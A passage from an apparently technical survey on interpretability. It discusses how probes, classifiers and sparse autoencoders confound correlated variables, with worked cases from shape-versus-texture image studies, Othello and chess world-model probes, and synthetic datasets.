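BiasBios gave the cleanest results in these experiments, with 93% of edits accepted and almost no sensitivity to gender after erasure. This may be due more to the biographies than to the method. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes probes that distinguish nurses from professors, trained on biographies in which gender predicted occupation perfectly. One such probe was 63% accurate on a set without the correlation. A probe trained on the same biased data after deleting pronouns and gendered honorifics reached 93.7%, and 89.2% for the worst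 combination of gender and occupation. That probe read an earlier layer, but at the first probe's layer this crude method still gave a large improvement, to 86.5%.

A few words that a simple rule can find thus carry most of the information about gender in these texts. An editor can swap them without changing the rest of the text, and a probe can ignore them and still keep most of its information about occupation. Food and service in CEBaB are harder to separate, and the variables that matter for safety may be even harder. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* gives the example of sycophancy and correctness in reward models. No list of words distinguishes a correct answer from one that merely agrees with the user, so someone would have to write pairs of such answers by hand and know which answer is correct in each.

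## Images with conflicting cues: shape against texture

Programs can make edits to photographs that people would have to make by hand in text. A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and its fur, so a network that labels it correctly may be using either one. *Style transfer*, a method that redraws one image with the surface patterns of another, can give the cat the skin of an elephant. If the network labels the new image "elephant", it has used the texture.

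### Sixteen shapes and sixteen textures

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 of these *cue-conflict images* for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used them to test convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. They started with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 classes such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 texture images, three per class. The textures were patches of skin or fur for animals, and crowds of bottles for the bottle class. They kept a source image only if all four networks in the experiment classified it correctly, so each network could recognise the objects and textures separately.

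They then made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class. In 80 images the two classes are the same, which leaves 1,200 with a conflict. Their main measure is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Answers that match neither class don't count.

These images form a crossed set with 16 classes each for shape and texture, which is better than having two. With two classes, a score can do well on conflict cases just by predicting the opposite of the nuisance variable. Here, a network that only avoided the texture class would still have 15 classes to choose from.

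Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture, and the networks did much worse than people. But these images look very different from the photographs the networks were trained on, so unfamiliarity could explain the failures. Style transfer keeps the image closer to an ordinary photograph.

### The first results and their cause

Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. This percentage, called shape bias, was much lower for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. These designs date from 2012 to 2015, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

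To test whether the architecture caused the texture bias, Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylized images had a shape bias of 81%. The training and test images came from different style-transfer algorithms, so the network had not just learned to undo one algorithm's effects. It also had a top-five accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary photographs, whereas a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on stylized images.

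Ordinary training gives a network little reason to learn outlines, because small patches carry much of the information needed to classify ordinary photographs. BagNet-9 combines evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels and can't relate distant parts of an image to each other. Its top five guesses still included the right class for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% of stylized ones.

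Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also traced the bias to the training data. They trained networks to identify either the large or the small letter in images of large letters made up of small ones. The networks learned the large letters at least as accurately. Random cropping, a standard training step, keeps only a random part of each photograph and so often removes part of the outline. Replacing it with a fixed central crop raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. With larger crops, colour distortion, blur, noise and longer training, the shape bias reached 62.2%, but accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

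### From answers to units

Shape bias is measured from a network's answers, so it doesn't show what the network's units encode. In *Shape or Texture* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues estimated how many units in a late layer encode each cue. They stylized photographs and paired images that shared only shape or only texture. A unit that encodes texture should respond similarly to objects from different categories in the same style, and a unit that encodes shape should respond similarly to the same shape in different styles. Networks with a higher shape bias had more shape units, and so did deeper networks. BagNets, which process only small image patches, had more texture units than shape units, as expected.

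This is a sensible way to link behaviour to units, but such counts are rough. Suppose each unit's activity in a layer is the sum of a shape part and a texture part with equal variance. Its activity will then correlate at 0.5 both across pairs that share shape and across pairs that share texture. The average correlations are the same in a layer where half the units encode only shape and half only texture. An estimate based on those averages therefore can't distinguish the two layers, although the first has no units that encode only shape. Two images in the same style also tend to share colours, so some of the "texture" units may be colour units.

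The cue-conflict images cross shape with texture, so a researcher can test a single unit more directly by calculating the main effect of each cue and their interaction, as in the experiments on number.

Hermann and colleagues used these images to test whether shape can be decoded from networks that mostly classify images by texture. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of an AlexNet and a ResNet-50, once to predict shape and once to predict texture. Chance accuracy is 6.25%.

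| Network and cue | Network's own answer matches the cue | Linear classifier on late convolutional activations |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, shape | 19.3% | 77.9% |
| AlexNet, texture | 32.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, shape | 16.3% | 66.2% |
| ResNet-50, texture | 41.1% | 80.9% |

The gap between the columns overstates how much information the networks leave unused, because the linear classifiers were trained on cue-conflict images and the networks only on photographs. But this difference in training applies to both cues, and the figures for texture roughly double from the first column to the second while those for shape quadruple, so it probably doesn't explain the result for shape on its own. Decoding accuracy for shape also fell in the layers after the last convolutional one, so the final layers seem to discard shape information that earlier layers contain.

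### What the ratio hides

Hermann and colleagues' standard ResNet-50, trained with random crops, gave the shape label for 11.7% of the images and the texture label for 48.4%. The ratio excludes the remaining 40%, for which the model gave neither label.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gives the shape answer on 8% of images and the texture answer on 2% gets the same shape bias as one that gives them on 80% and 20%. Shape bias can therefore rise even if the network gets no better at using shape. A network that guesses at random among the 16 classes has a shape bias of 50%, so damaging a texture-biased network should make it look more shape-biased. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of several ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, shape bias did rise, while accuracy on ImageNet fell.

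The textures in these images are also hard for people to identify. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture class of each image. They got the shape right 78% of the time but the texture only 42% of the time, and they often disagreed with each other about the texture. This weakens the original comparison with people, because some of the 95.9% must reflect textures that the participants couldn't identify, not a preference for shape. It may also explain why people still gave many shape answers when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore the shape.

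Style transfer doesn't separate the cues cleanly either. In some images, contours from the texture source remain visible, so a "texture" answer may be a response to shape. To look for this leakage, Kim and colleagues compared many networks' accuracy on each class in the cue-conflict images with their accuracy on silhouettes and line drawings. Accuracy on the shape cue was correlated with accuracy on line drawings but not on silhouettes, and accuracy on the texture cue was also correlated with these measures of shape. The correlations are indirect evidence, since some classes may be easier in every format, but the leaked contours can be seen directly in the images.

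Kim and colleagues' last objection is that the test counts only 16 classes, although ImageNet networks choose among 1,000. If a network's first guess is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test records "cat". For convolutional networks, they report average accuracies of 4% for shape and 21% for texture with all categories, and 20% and 30% with the restricted set. The effect on shape bias can be small, though. ResNet-50's was 18–19% with all categories and 22% with the restricted set. The restriction is also reasonable because the human participants had only 16 options.

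### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture class covers more of the image than the shape class. One of Geirhos and colleagues' controls supports this. When they filled a silhouette with texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was weaker. Burgert and colleagues also suspect that the outline icons on the response screen nudged people towards shape.

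Their alternative is to suppress one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy a network loses. They used 800 photographs from 16 classes and four main changes:

- Global shape: cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the squares.
- Local shape: do the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose squares are about 37 pixels wide.
- Texture: apply a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
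- Colour: convert the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test and chose from written class names instead of icons. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained after each change. CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
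| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. They also trained ResNet-50s on aerial and satellite images, which made the networks depend more on texture, and on medical images, where several networks depended heavily on colour. These networks all had the same architecture, so the results agree with the earlier evidence that a network's use of cues comes largely from its data.

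### Preference and reliance

A network can have a low shape bias and still lose a lot of accuracy when shape is suppressed. Cue-conflict images measure *preference*, the cue that decides the network's answer when shape and texture disagree, while suppression measures *reliance*, the accuracy the network loses when one cue is missing.

Suppose a network classifies images by texture when the texture is clear and by shape otherwise. It is given 1,000 photographs from 16 classes. The shape is clear in all of them, but the texture is clear in only 400, perhaps because the objects in the other 600 are far away or made of plain metal.

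| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 100% correct |
| Cue-conflict images with clear textures | Shape bias of 0% |
| Texture removed | 100% correct |
| Shape removed | 44% correct |

Without shape, the network correctly classifies the 400 photographs with a clear texture and guesses on the other 600, getting about 38 of those right. It always prefers texture but relies only on shape, and we can't predict one from the other without knowing how often each cue is available.

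Suppressing one cue at a time can also miss a network's reliance on redundant cues. If the texture were clear in all 1,000 photographs, the network could lose either shape or texture without making a mistake, and the test would show no reliance on either. Removing several cues together exposes this redundancy. When Burgert and colleagues did so with ImageNet-pretrained networks, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture, and close to chance with only colour.

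Preference is usually more relevant than reliance for a probe or a unit, because the question is which variable changes the score. Reliance matters more for predicting how a classifier will fail when a cue is missing, for example in fog.

### Were the suppressions equally strong?

Comparing 80% with 28% is fair only if the filter removes about as much texture as the shuffle removes local shape. But by Burgert and colleagues' measurements, the filter left 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A network might lose more accuracy from the shuffle simply because the shuffle changes the image more drastically. The 52% and 18% figures aren't on a common scale, though. The shape measure compares edges position by position, so moving a square lowers it even if everything inside the square is intact.

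Shuffling also creates straight lines where the squares meet. As a control, Burgert and colleagues pasted only these lines onto intact photographs.

| Grid | ResNet-50, basic training: lines only | ResNet-50, basic training: full shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 95% | 92% |
| 4 × 4 | 81% | 55% |
| 8 × 8 | 54% | 7% |

They correctly conclude that the lines alone don't explain the loss, but the lines do explain a good part of it. For the 6 × 6 grid, the lines would probably reduce this network's accuracy by between a fifth and a half. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 91% of its accuracy with the lines of the 8 × 8 grid. Newer networks may therefore seem independent of local shape partly because they tolerate grid lines.

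The choice of photographs also matters. Burgert and colleagues mostly used photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. These probably contain several strong cues at once, so losing one does less harm than usual. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, an average of 62% of accuracy remained without texture and 24% without local shape. Selection may not account for the whole difference, because choosing among 1,000 classes is also harder than choosing among 16. Local shape still mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes, but the finding that a standard network keeps 80% of its accuracy without texture did not hold up.

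Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, whereas Burgert and colleagues would call the contours of each bottle local shape. Cutting an image into 37-pixel squares destroys both. The basic ResNet-50 lost much less from the 3 × 3 shuffle, which breaks up the overall outline but keeps larger pieces intact. Both sets of results are therefore compatible with a network that uses small-scale structure much more than the outline of the whole object, and the two groups differ mainly on whether to call that structure texture.

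### A benchmark with one cue per image

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows each cue separately. It uses 300 source images for each of 20 classes, ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. For the shape images, a program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws its contours in white on black. For the texture images, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so no outline remains. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

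The network ranks all 1,000 ImageNet categories for each image. If the correct class has rank rᵢ for image i, then

sensitivity = average of 1/rᵢ.

Kim and colleagues score a network by the reciprocal of the rank it gives the correct class, so first place scores 1, second place 0.5 and hundredth place 0.01. They calculate this score, called sensitivity, separately for shape and texture, and define shape preference as shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two. The two sensitivities also show whether the network recognises either cue, which the original ratio does not.

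The table compares four networks on both benchmarks. Adversarial training uses images with small perturbations chosen to mislead the network.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference | Shape bias, cue-conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% | 7% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% | 22% |
| ResNet-50, stylized and ordinary images | 0.73 | 0.51 | 59% | 37% |
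| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% | 74% |

The result for BagNet-9 is reassuring, because a network that sees only 9×9-pixel patches shouldn't recognise an hourglass by its outline. In the last row, adversarial training more than tripled the shape bias on cue-conflict images, but the network became worse at recognising pure shapes. The higher ratio alone therefore does not mean that the network learned more about shape. It may still correctly describe what the network does when cues conflict, which a test without conflicts can't measure.

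Shape preference on REFINED-BIAS therefore compares two abilities and doesn't measure preference when the cues conflict. It also depends on the choice of classes. The benchmark measures shape on clocks and hourglasses and texture on strawberries and cheetahs, so no class contributes to both numbers. Replacing the hourglass with something harder to draw would lower every network's shape sensitivity and make them all look more texture-biased. ResNet-50's score of 50% doesn't show that it uses the two cues equally in photographs.

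Kim and colleagues checked their REFINED-BIAS benchmark against their expectations for five groups of training methods. They expected four groups to increase shape preference and adversarial training to have no effect. REFINED-BIAS matched all five expectations, while the cue-conflict images matched only one. When they repeated the test with classes that lack a distinctive shape or texture, none of the four expected increases was significant (p between 0.07 and 0.92), but adversarial training had a significant effect (p = 0.006). They take this as a reason to use distinctive classes. Such classes do give a clearer signal, but the benchmark's conclusions may not hold for ordinary ones. The expectations are also debatable, so matching them is weak validation. For example, adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small perturbations, which could plausibly reduce its use of fine texture.

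### Images that force models to disagree

All of these tests require someone to decide in advance which two cues to separate. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, removed this requirement by letting the models determine the images. They took two classifiers of handwritten digits, A and B, and searched for an image that A confidently reads as a 7 and B confidently reads as a 3. The search starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase

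controversiality = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is the probability that A assigns to the presence of a 7. The minimum is high only if all four conditions hold. A and B can't both be right about such an image, so a human judgement will count against at least one of them, and against both if people see neither digit.

Golan and colleagues compared nine digit classifiers this way. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. Images made using two conventional classifiers mostly looked meaningless to people, although each classifier confidently detected a digit. Another model was *generative*: it had learned what images of each digit look like and chose the digit that best explained the image. In images made using this model and a conventional classifier, people usually saw the digit that the generative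 model detected.

The generative model predicted the human ratings best over all 820 images, but the conventional classifiers predicted them better on the ordinary digits alone, so a comparison on ordinary test data would have reversed the ranking. No model matched people as well as people matched each other, either here or in a second experiment with seven classifiers of small photographs.

A hand-made conflict is a special case of this approach, in which the two models are "answers by shape" and "answers by texture". The search can also find differences that nobody has thought of. In principle, it could compare two equally accurate probes, such as those that Klein found to differ several-fold in nuisance sensitivity. Image probes would be easier to compare than text probes, because a program can adjust the pixels in an image gradually but has to replace whole words in a text.

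In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) extended the method from networks' answers to their activations. They compared six networks with the same architecture but different training, using the distance between each network's activations for two faces to predict how different the faces look to people. Thirty people judged each of three sets of face pairs. The first set was random, the second covered the range from identical to very different in even steps, and the third was optimized to make the networks' predictions diverge.

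On the first two sets, no network was significantly better than all the others. People's judgements of the evenly spaced set were very consistent, but every network predicted them almost as well as possible. One network beat the other five on the optimized set, and again on a second optimized set. This network had learned to recover the settings of a 3D face model from a rendered face. The same face model had generated all the test images, which gave the network an advantage that might disappear with other faces.

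Controversial images show that two models differ but not which variable is responsible, so someone still has to inspect the images or edit them one property at a time. The method also depends on having models that disagree. If every candidate model uses texture in the same way, the search won't favor images that reveal this, but an image of a cat with elephant skin would still reveal it.

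## Synthetic data and games with known variables

Photographs and reviews contain many unlabelled variables, any of which might explain why a score passed a test. When a program generates the inputs, the researcher knows the value of every variable it used and can choose how strongly any two correlate. If the network is small enough to train from scratch, the researcher can also choose these correlations in its training data.

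However, researchers can know every variable and still test for the wrong one. Those who studied the board game Othello knew the rules and the exact position after every move, but they started with the wrong variable.

### Black discs or my discs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can change discs several squares away, so working out the board from a list of moves takes a fair amount of calculation.

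Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model's input was the list of moves, not the board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

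Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares in every layer, not much better than the 26.7% or more for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, but their error on the untrained network stayed at about 25%. They concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

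Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found a simpler explanation. The model predicts moves for both players, so whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") is more useful for prediction than whether it is black. Black moves first, so "black" and "mine" match on odd moves and are opposite on even ones.

| Player to move | Disc | Black | Mine |
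|---|---|---|---|
| Black (odd moves) | Black | + | + |
| Black (odd moves) | White | − | − |
| White (even moves) | Black | + | − |
| White (even moves) | White | − | + |

A linear probe trained only on odd moves was nearly perfect on odd moves, which is consistent with it tracking either "black" or "mine". On even moves, a probe that tracks "black" should still work, while one that tracks "mine" should label every black disc white and every white disc black. Nanda found that the probe worked fairly well on even moves once its output was reversed, so it tracked "mine". Truth probes can similarly give inverted answers on negated sentences.

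Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the two descriptions on all moves together.

| Probe | Accuracy at its best layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, for mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The linear colour probe's 75% is about what a probe would get if it knew which squares were empty and guessed the colour of every disc, since discs cover slightly more than half of the squares on average over a game. The list of moves directly determines which squares hold discs. The linear probe therefore seems to have learned almost nothing about colour. A direction for "mine" correlates positively with "black" on odd moves and negatively on even ones, so the correlations cancel out over a whole game.

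The nonlinear probe can decode a piece's colour because it can combine "mine" with whose turn it is. A linear probe works only if the researcher trains it to predict ownership instead. The generator supplied both colour and whose turn it was, but someone still had to think of combining them into "mine". Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning that the categories people find natural may not be the ones a network uses.

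### Editing the board inside the network

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information that their probes decoded. They adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and repeated this at each later layer. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's N most probable moves, counting as errors both the illegal moves among the model's N and the legal moves missing from them. The average fell from 2.68 errors per position without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which again rules out memorised games as the explanation.

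Gradient descent can find changes that alter the output in some unnatural way. Nanda and colleagues got equally good results by simply adding a probe direction to the activations at every layer. Pushing a disc towards "mine" or "yours" reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and pushing it towards "empty" reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

The evidence that the direction represents "mine" rather than "black" comes from using it on both players' turns. A single edit can't separate the two, because on Black's turn both predict the same new board. Adding "mine" should make a disc black when Black is to move and white when White is. If the direction represented "black", the edits would fail on White's turns, and the average error would be much higher than 0.10 unless nearly all the test positions had Black to move.

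The board representation doesn't explain everything the model does. From about move 30, the model often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes could first decode the whole board correctly. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough to find them. Editing the board representation still worked in late positions, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests that the model uses the board representation alongside some other method.

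A variable can also be decodable at layers where the model doesn't use it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found that information about the board could be decoded linearly even in models with a single layer and a single attention head. In models with more layers, this information generally increased in later layers, but editing it changed the predicted moves only at certain layers near the middle.

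### Chess and human games

Random games are convenient because they lack the correlations that players' strategies introduce. Li and colleagues also trained a model on roughly 110,000 human Othello games, and even nonlinear probes on that model misclassified 9.4% of board squares. Clear board representations may appear only with artificial data, or the model may simply have had too few games to learn from.

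Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, provides good evidence for the second explanation. Karvonen trained models with 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human chess games, written as plain text. Linear probes on the larger model identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. (If errors on different squares were independent, 99.6% per square would mean a perfect board 77% of the time.)

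The evidence that this model also uses "mine" and "yours" is weaker than in Othello. Karvonen trained one set of probes on White's turns and another on Black's, and within each set "white" and "mine" are perfectly correlated. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024) reports that a single white-or-black probe for all moves reached only 86% accuracy, against about 99% for separate probes. This shows that no single linear readout of colour works well on both players' turns, but the same result would occur if the model used unrelated directions for the two players. Testing the White-turn probes on Black's turns with the colours swapped would distinguish between these explanations, as it did in Othello.

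To test whether the model uses the directions found by the probes, Karvonen chose a piece that the model was about to move, subtracted the direction for that piece on that square, and sampled five new moves. The share of moves that would be legal without the piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%. Part of this increase could come from discouraging the model from moving that piece. The drop in legality on the actual board, from 99.9% to 85.4%, is better evidence, because it came from the model moving other pieces onto the occupied square as if it were empty. The edit was not perfectly selective, since it also made other pawns less distinct in the probes' output.

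Using human games reintroduces the problem of unlabelled variables. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen acknowledges that the probe might track something that mostly correlates with skill, perhaps the choice of opening. Adding a skill direction to the activations raised the model's win rate against a weak chess program from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves, but only from 69.6% to 72.3% in ordinary games. These results show that the direction affects how well the model plays, but they don't rule out that it represents how competent the game has looked so far, which would have much the same effect.

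Chess also lets researchers score dictionary elements against known facts. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained over 500 sparse autoencoders for each game and searched for elements that detect properties such as "there is a knight on f3". In one of their measures, an element counts as a detector of a property if the property holds at least 95% of the time when the element is active. An element that responds to one common arrangement of pieces would therefore count as a detector of every piece in it. Measuring precision on ordinary games can't show which of these pieces the element depends on, but testing it on boards with one of them moved could.

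### Directions with shared parts

The Othello probes treat each square separately, which gives 64 × 3 = 192 directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether these directions have parts in common. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state (mine, yours or empty). It also learns a linear map from the activations to a matrix B, and scores a square and state by

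score = rᵀ B f.

The probe used 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, and reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the separate probes. A generic compression of the separate probes to about the same size reached only 85% accuracy, so the directions have more specific structure than a low-rank matrix.

The learned square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variance in how similar their vectors were. Neighbouring discs are correlated in real games, so this pattern could have come from the games rather than the model. To check, Lee and colleagues kept the same boards but replaced the model's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each square and state. Distance then explained 24% of the variance, and only 3% for boards with every square filled at random. The statistics of the games and the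 probe's design can therefore explain a good part of the layout, but not all of it. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model builds its representation of the board from these parts, and their edits can't show that it does, because edits with the separate probes worked about as well.

### Which of two redundant cues a network learns

The rules of Othello fix how its variables are related, but in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen set the correlation between variables themselves. They generated 100,000 images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and trained new AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks on selections from them at each level of correlation.

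When two properties both predicted the class perfectly, colour was much easier to decode from the trained networks than shape, and shape much easier than texture. Training sometimes made the less favoured of the two properties harder to decode than it had been before. The untrained networks already showed the same order.

If a network has discarded information about shape, a probe that can't find shape may be working properly, and retraining it on a crossed set can't restore that information.

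They also varied the correlation between the two properties when only one of them predicted the class perfectly. As the correlation rose, the second property's decodability stayed roughly constant, usually somewhat below its level in an untrained network, until the two properties matched in 90% of images.

In a third experiment, neither cue always matched the label. The inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first half carried an easy cue that a single linear layer could extract, and the second half carried a hard one that required an XOR computation. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time, but a small five-layer network relied more on the easy cue when that cue matched only 80% of the time. The easy cue could be decoded from the network even when it didn't help predict the label, but the hard cue could be decoded only when the network used it. The network was trained on 256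 examples, and with more data it might have learned the hard cue at the same settings.

Hermann and Lampinen suggest that examining an untrained network can predict, with little compute, which cue training will favour. The order of the cues probably doesn't carry over to other images. Texture came last here, but networks trained on ImageNet photographs often follow texture when it conflicts with shape. Texture may be easier to use in photographs than in the generated images, where it was a fine pattern inside a small object.

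### Sentences from a grammar

Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences for their probes and autoencoders. Each sentence had a label for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then raised the correlation between two of these values, such as positive sentiment and science, by repeating sentences that had both. They kept the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, frozen.

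For each concept, they found the dictionary element whose activity correlated best with the true labels. For the probes, they used the output of that concept's probe. They then averaged the correlations over the concepts. A method that isolates the concepts should get a high average that stays flat as the correlation between concepts in its training data rises.

Probes did best by a clear margin up to a correlation of 0.9, despite their decline after 0.5. The autoencoders differed in what they assume about the activations:

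- Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the most active elements, did well overall but less well on positive sentiment.
- SpADE autoencoders, which make weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged, were stable up to 0.5 and then declined, like the probes.
- SSAEs, which learn from the difference between the activations for two sentences, were at or near the top among autoencoders and stayed stable up to a correlation of 1.

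More data of the same kind probably wouldn't prevent the decline in the probes' performance, because training on correlated variables favors a score that mixes them. The averages may also understate the problem, because they include concepts whose correlations didn't change.

At full correlation, the difficulty becomes one of logic. Suppose that every positive sentence is about science and every science sentence is positive, so that T = N throughout the training data. The score

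wT + (1 − w)N

then has the same value on every training sentence for any w. Nothing in the data favours w = 1, which tracks sentiment, over w = 0, which tracks science. The training method will still produce some value of w, but its own preferences determine which. A positive sentence about fantasy breaks the tie, because there the score equals w.

The SSAE result seems to contradict this only because it depends on an additional assumption: SSAEs learn from pairs of sentences, and only a few concepts change within each pair. Such a pair is similar to a counterfactual edit and provides information that separate sentences lack.

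Mueller and colleagues also found that most dictionary elements predicted only one concept, but each concept was spread over several elements. When a probe could use only a limited number of elements, its accuracy typically levelled off at about ten. By these measures, the autoencoders had separated the concepts well, though not into single elements.

### Steering changed the wrong concepts too

If an element stands for one concept, increasing its activity should change that concept and leave the others alone. Mueller and colleagues took the best element for each concept value and set it to five times its highest activity in the training data. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every concept value changed. From these changes they calculated two ratios:

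- Selectivity = the element's effect on its own concept value, divided by the sum of its effects on the values of other concepts.
- Independence = the same effect, divided by the sum of the effects that other concepts' elements have on this value.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in its training data | Selectivity, Pythia / Gemma | Independence, Pythia / Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.1 | 0.29 / 0.25 | 0.32 / 0.24 |
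| Standard (ReLU) | 0.9 | 0.31 / 0.29 | 0.30 / 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.43 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.49 / 0.76 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 / 0.37 | 0.42 / 0.50 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 / 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.72 |

These are averages, and the best individual elements had a selectivity of up to 1.29. A selectivity of 0.29 means that the unintended effects add up to more than three times the intended one. That sum covers seven to nine other values and counts a shift from active to passive voice twice, so a typical unintended effect was a bit less than half the size of the intended one. This is still large for elements that had looked specific to one concept.

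Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 had no consistent effect on either ratio, so correlated training data can't be the main cause. The directions may overlap in the model itself, as Klein found for food and service, or later layers may spread a change in one concept to others.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two elements at once. The combined effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. In factorial terms, the elements had main effects on the wrong concepts but almost no interaction. A lack of interaction between two elements is therefore no evidence that each controls a single concept.

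The size of these effects is uncertain for two reasons. Five times the highest observed activity is far outside what the model normally produces, and a smaller increase might be more selective. Mueller and colleagues also measured the effects with probes, which can themselves confuse concepts. They checked that the probes worked on ordinary sentences, but the probes may be less accurate on such unusual activations.

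### A login protocol where order matters

Generating a dataset sometimes lets researchers rule out a whole class of shortcuts without listing each one. A 2026 experiment did this with about 4,000 simulated sessions of a login system, which the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B read but did not act on. Three failed logins lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the count of failures. At any point, a session is in one of six states, such as "logged in", "two failures" or "locked". The text never names the state, so a reader has to infer it from the events.

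A linear probe identified the state in 88.6% of cases, while a classifier that saw only the text did so in 76.9%. The text classifier's high accuracy shows that many sessions are easy to classify from the text. For example, three failed logins and nothing else always mean a locked account.

The more informative cases are those where the same events in a different order lead to a different state. For example, a login followed by a logout leaves the user logged out, and the reverse order leaves them logged in. Because the experimenter knew every event and state, they could calculate the best score that any method could get from the events and their counts without their order. That limit was 60.4%, and the probe scored 80.8%, so no shortcut that ignores order, known or unknown, can explain the difference.

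The test doesn't rule out shortcuts that use only part of the event order. For example, knowing whether the last successful event was a login or a logout would identify several states without tracking the full protocol. The probe's errors are consistent with such a shortcut. On order-dependent cases, it distinguished "two failures" from "locked", which requires counting, only 50.8% of the time, where chance is 50%. Stating the rules in the prompt raised this only to 56%.

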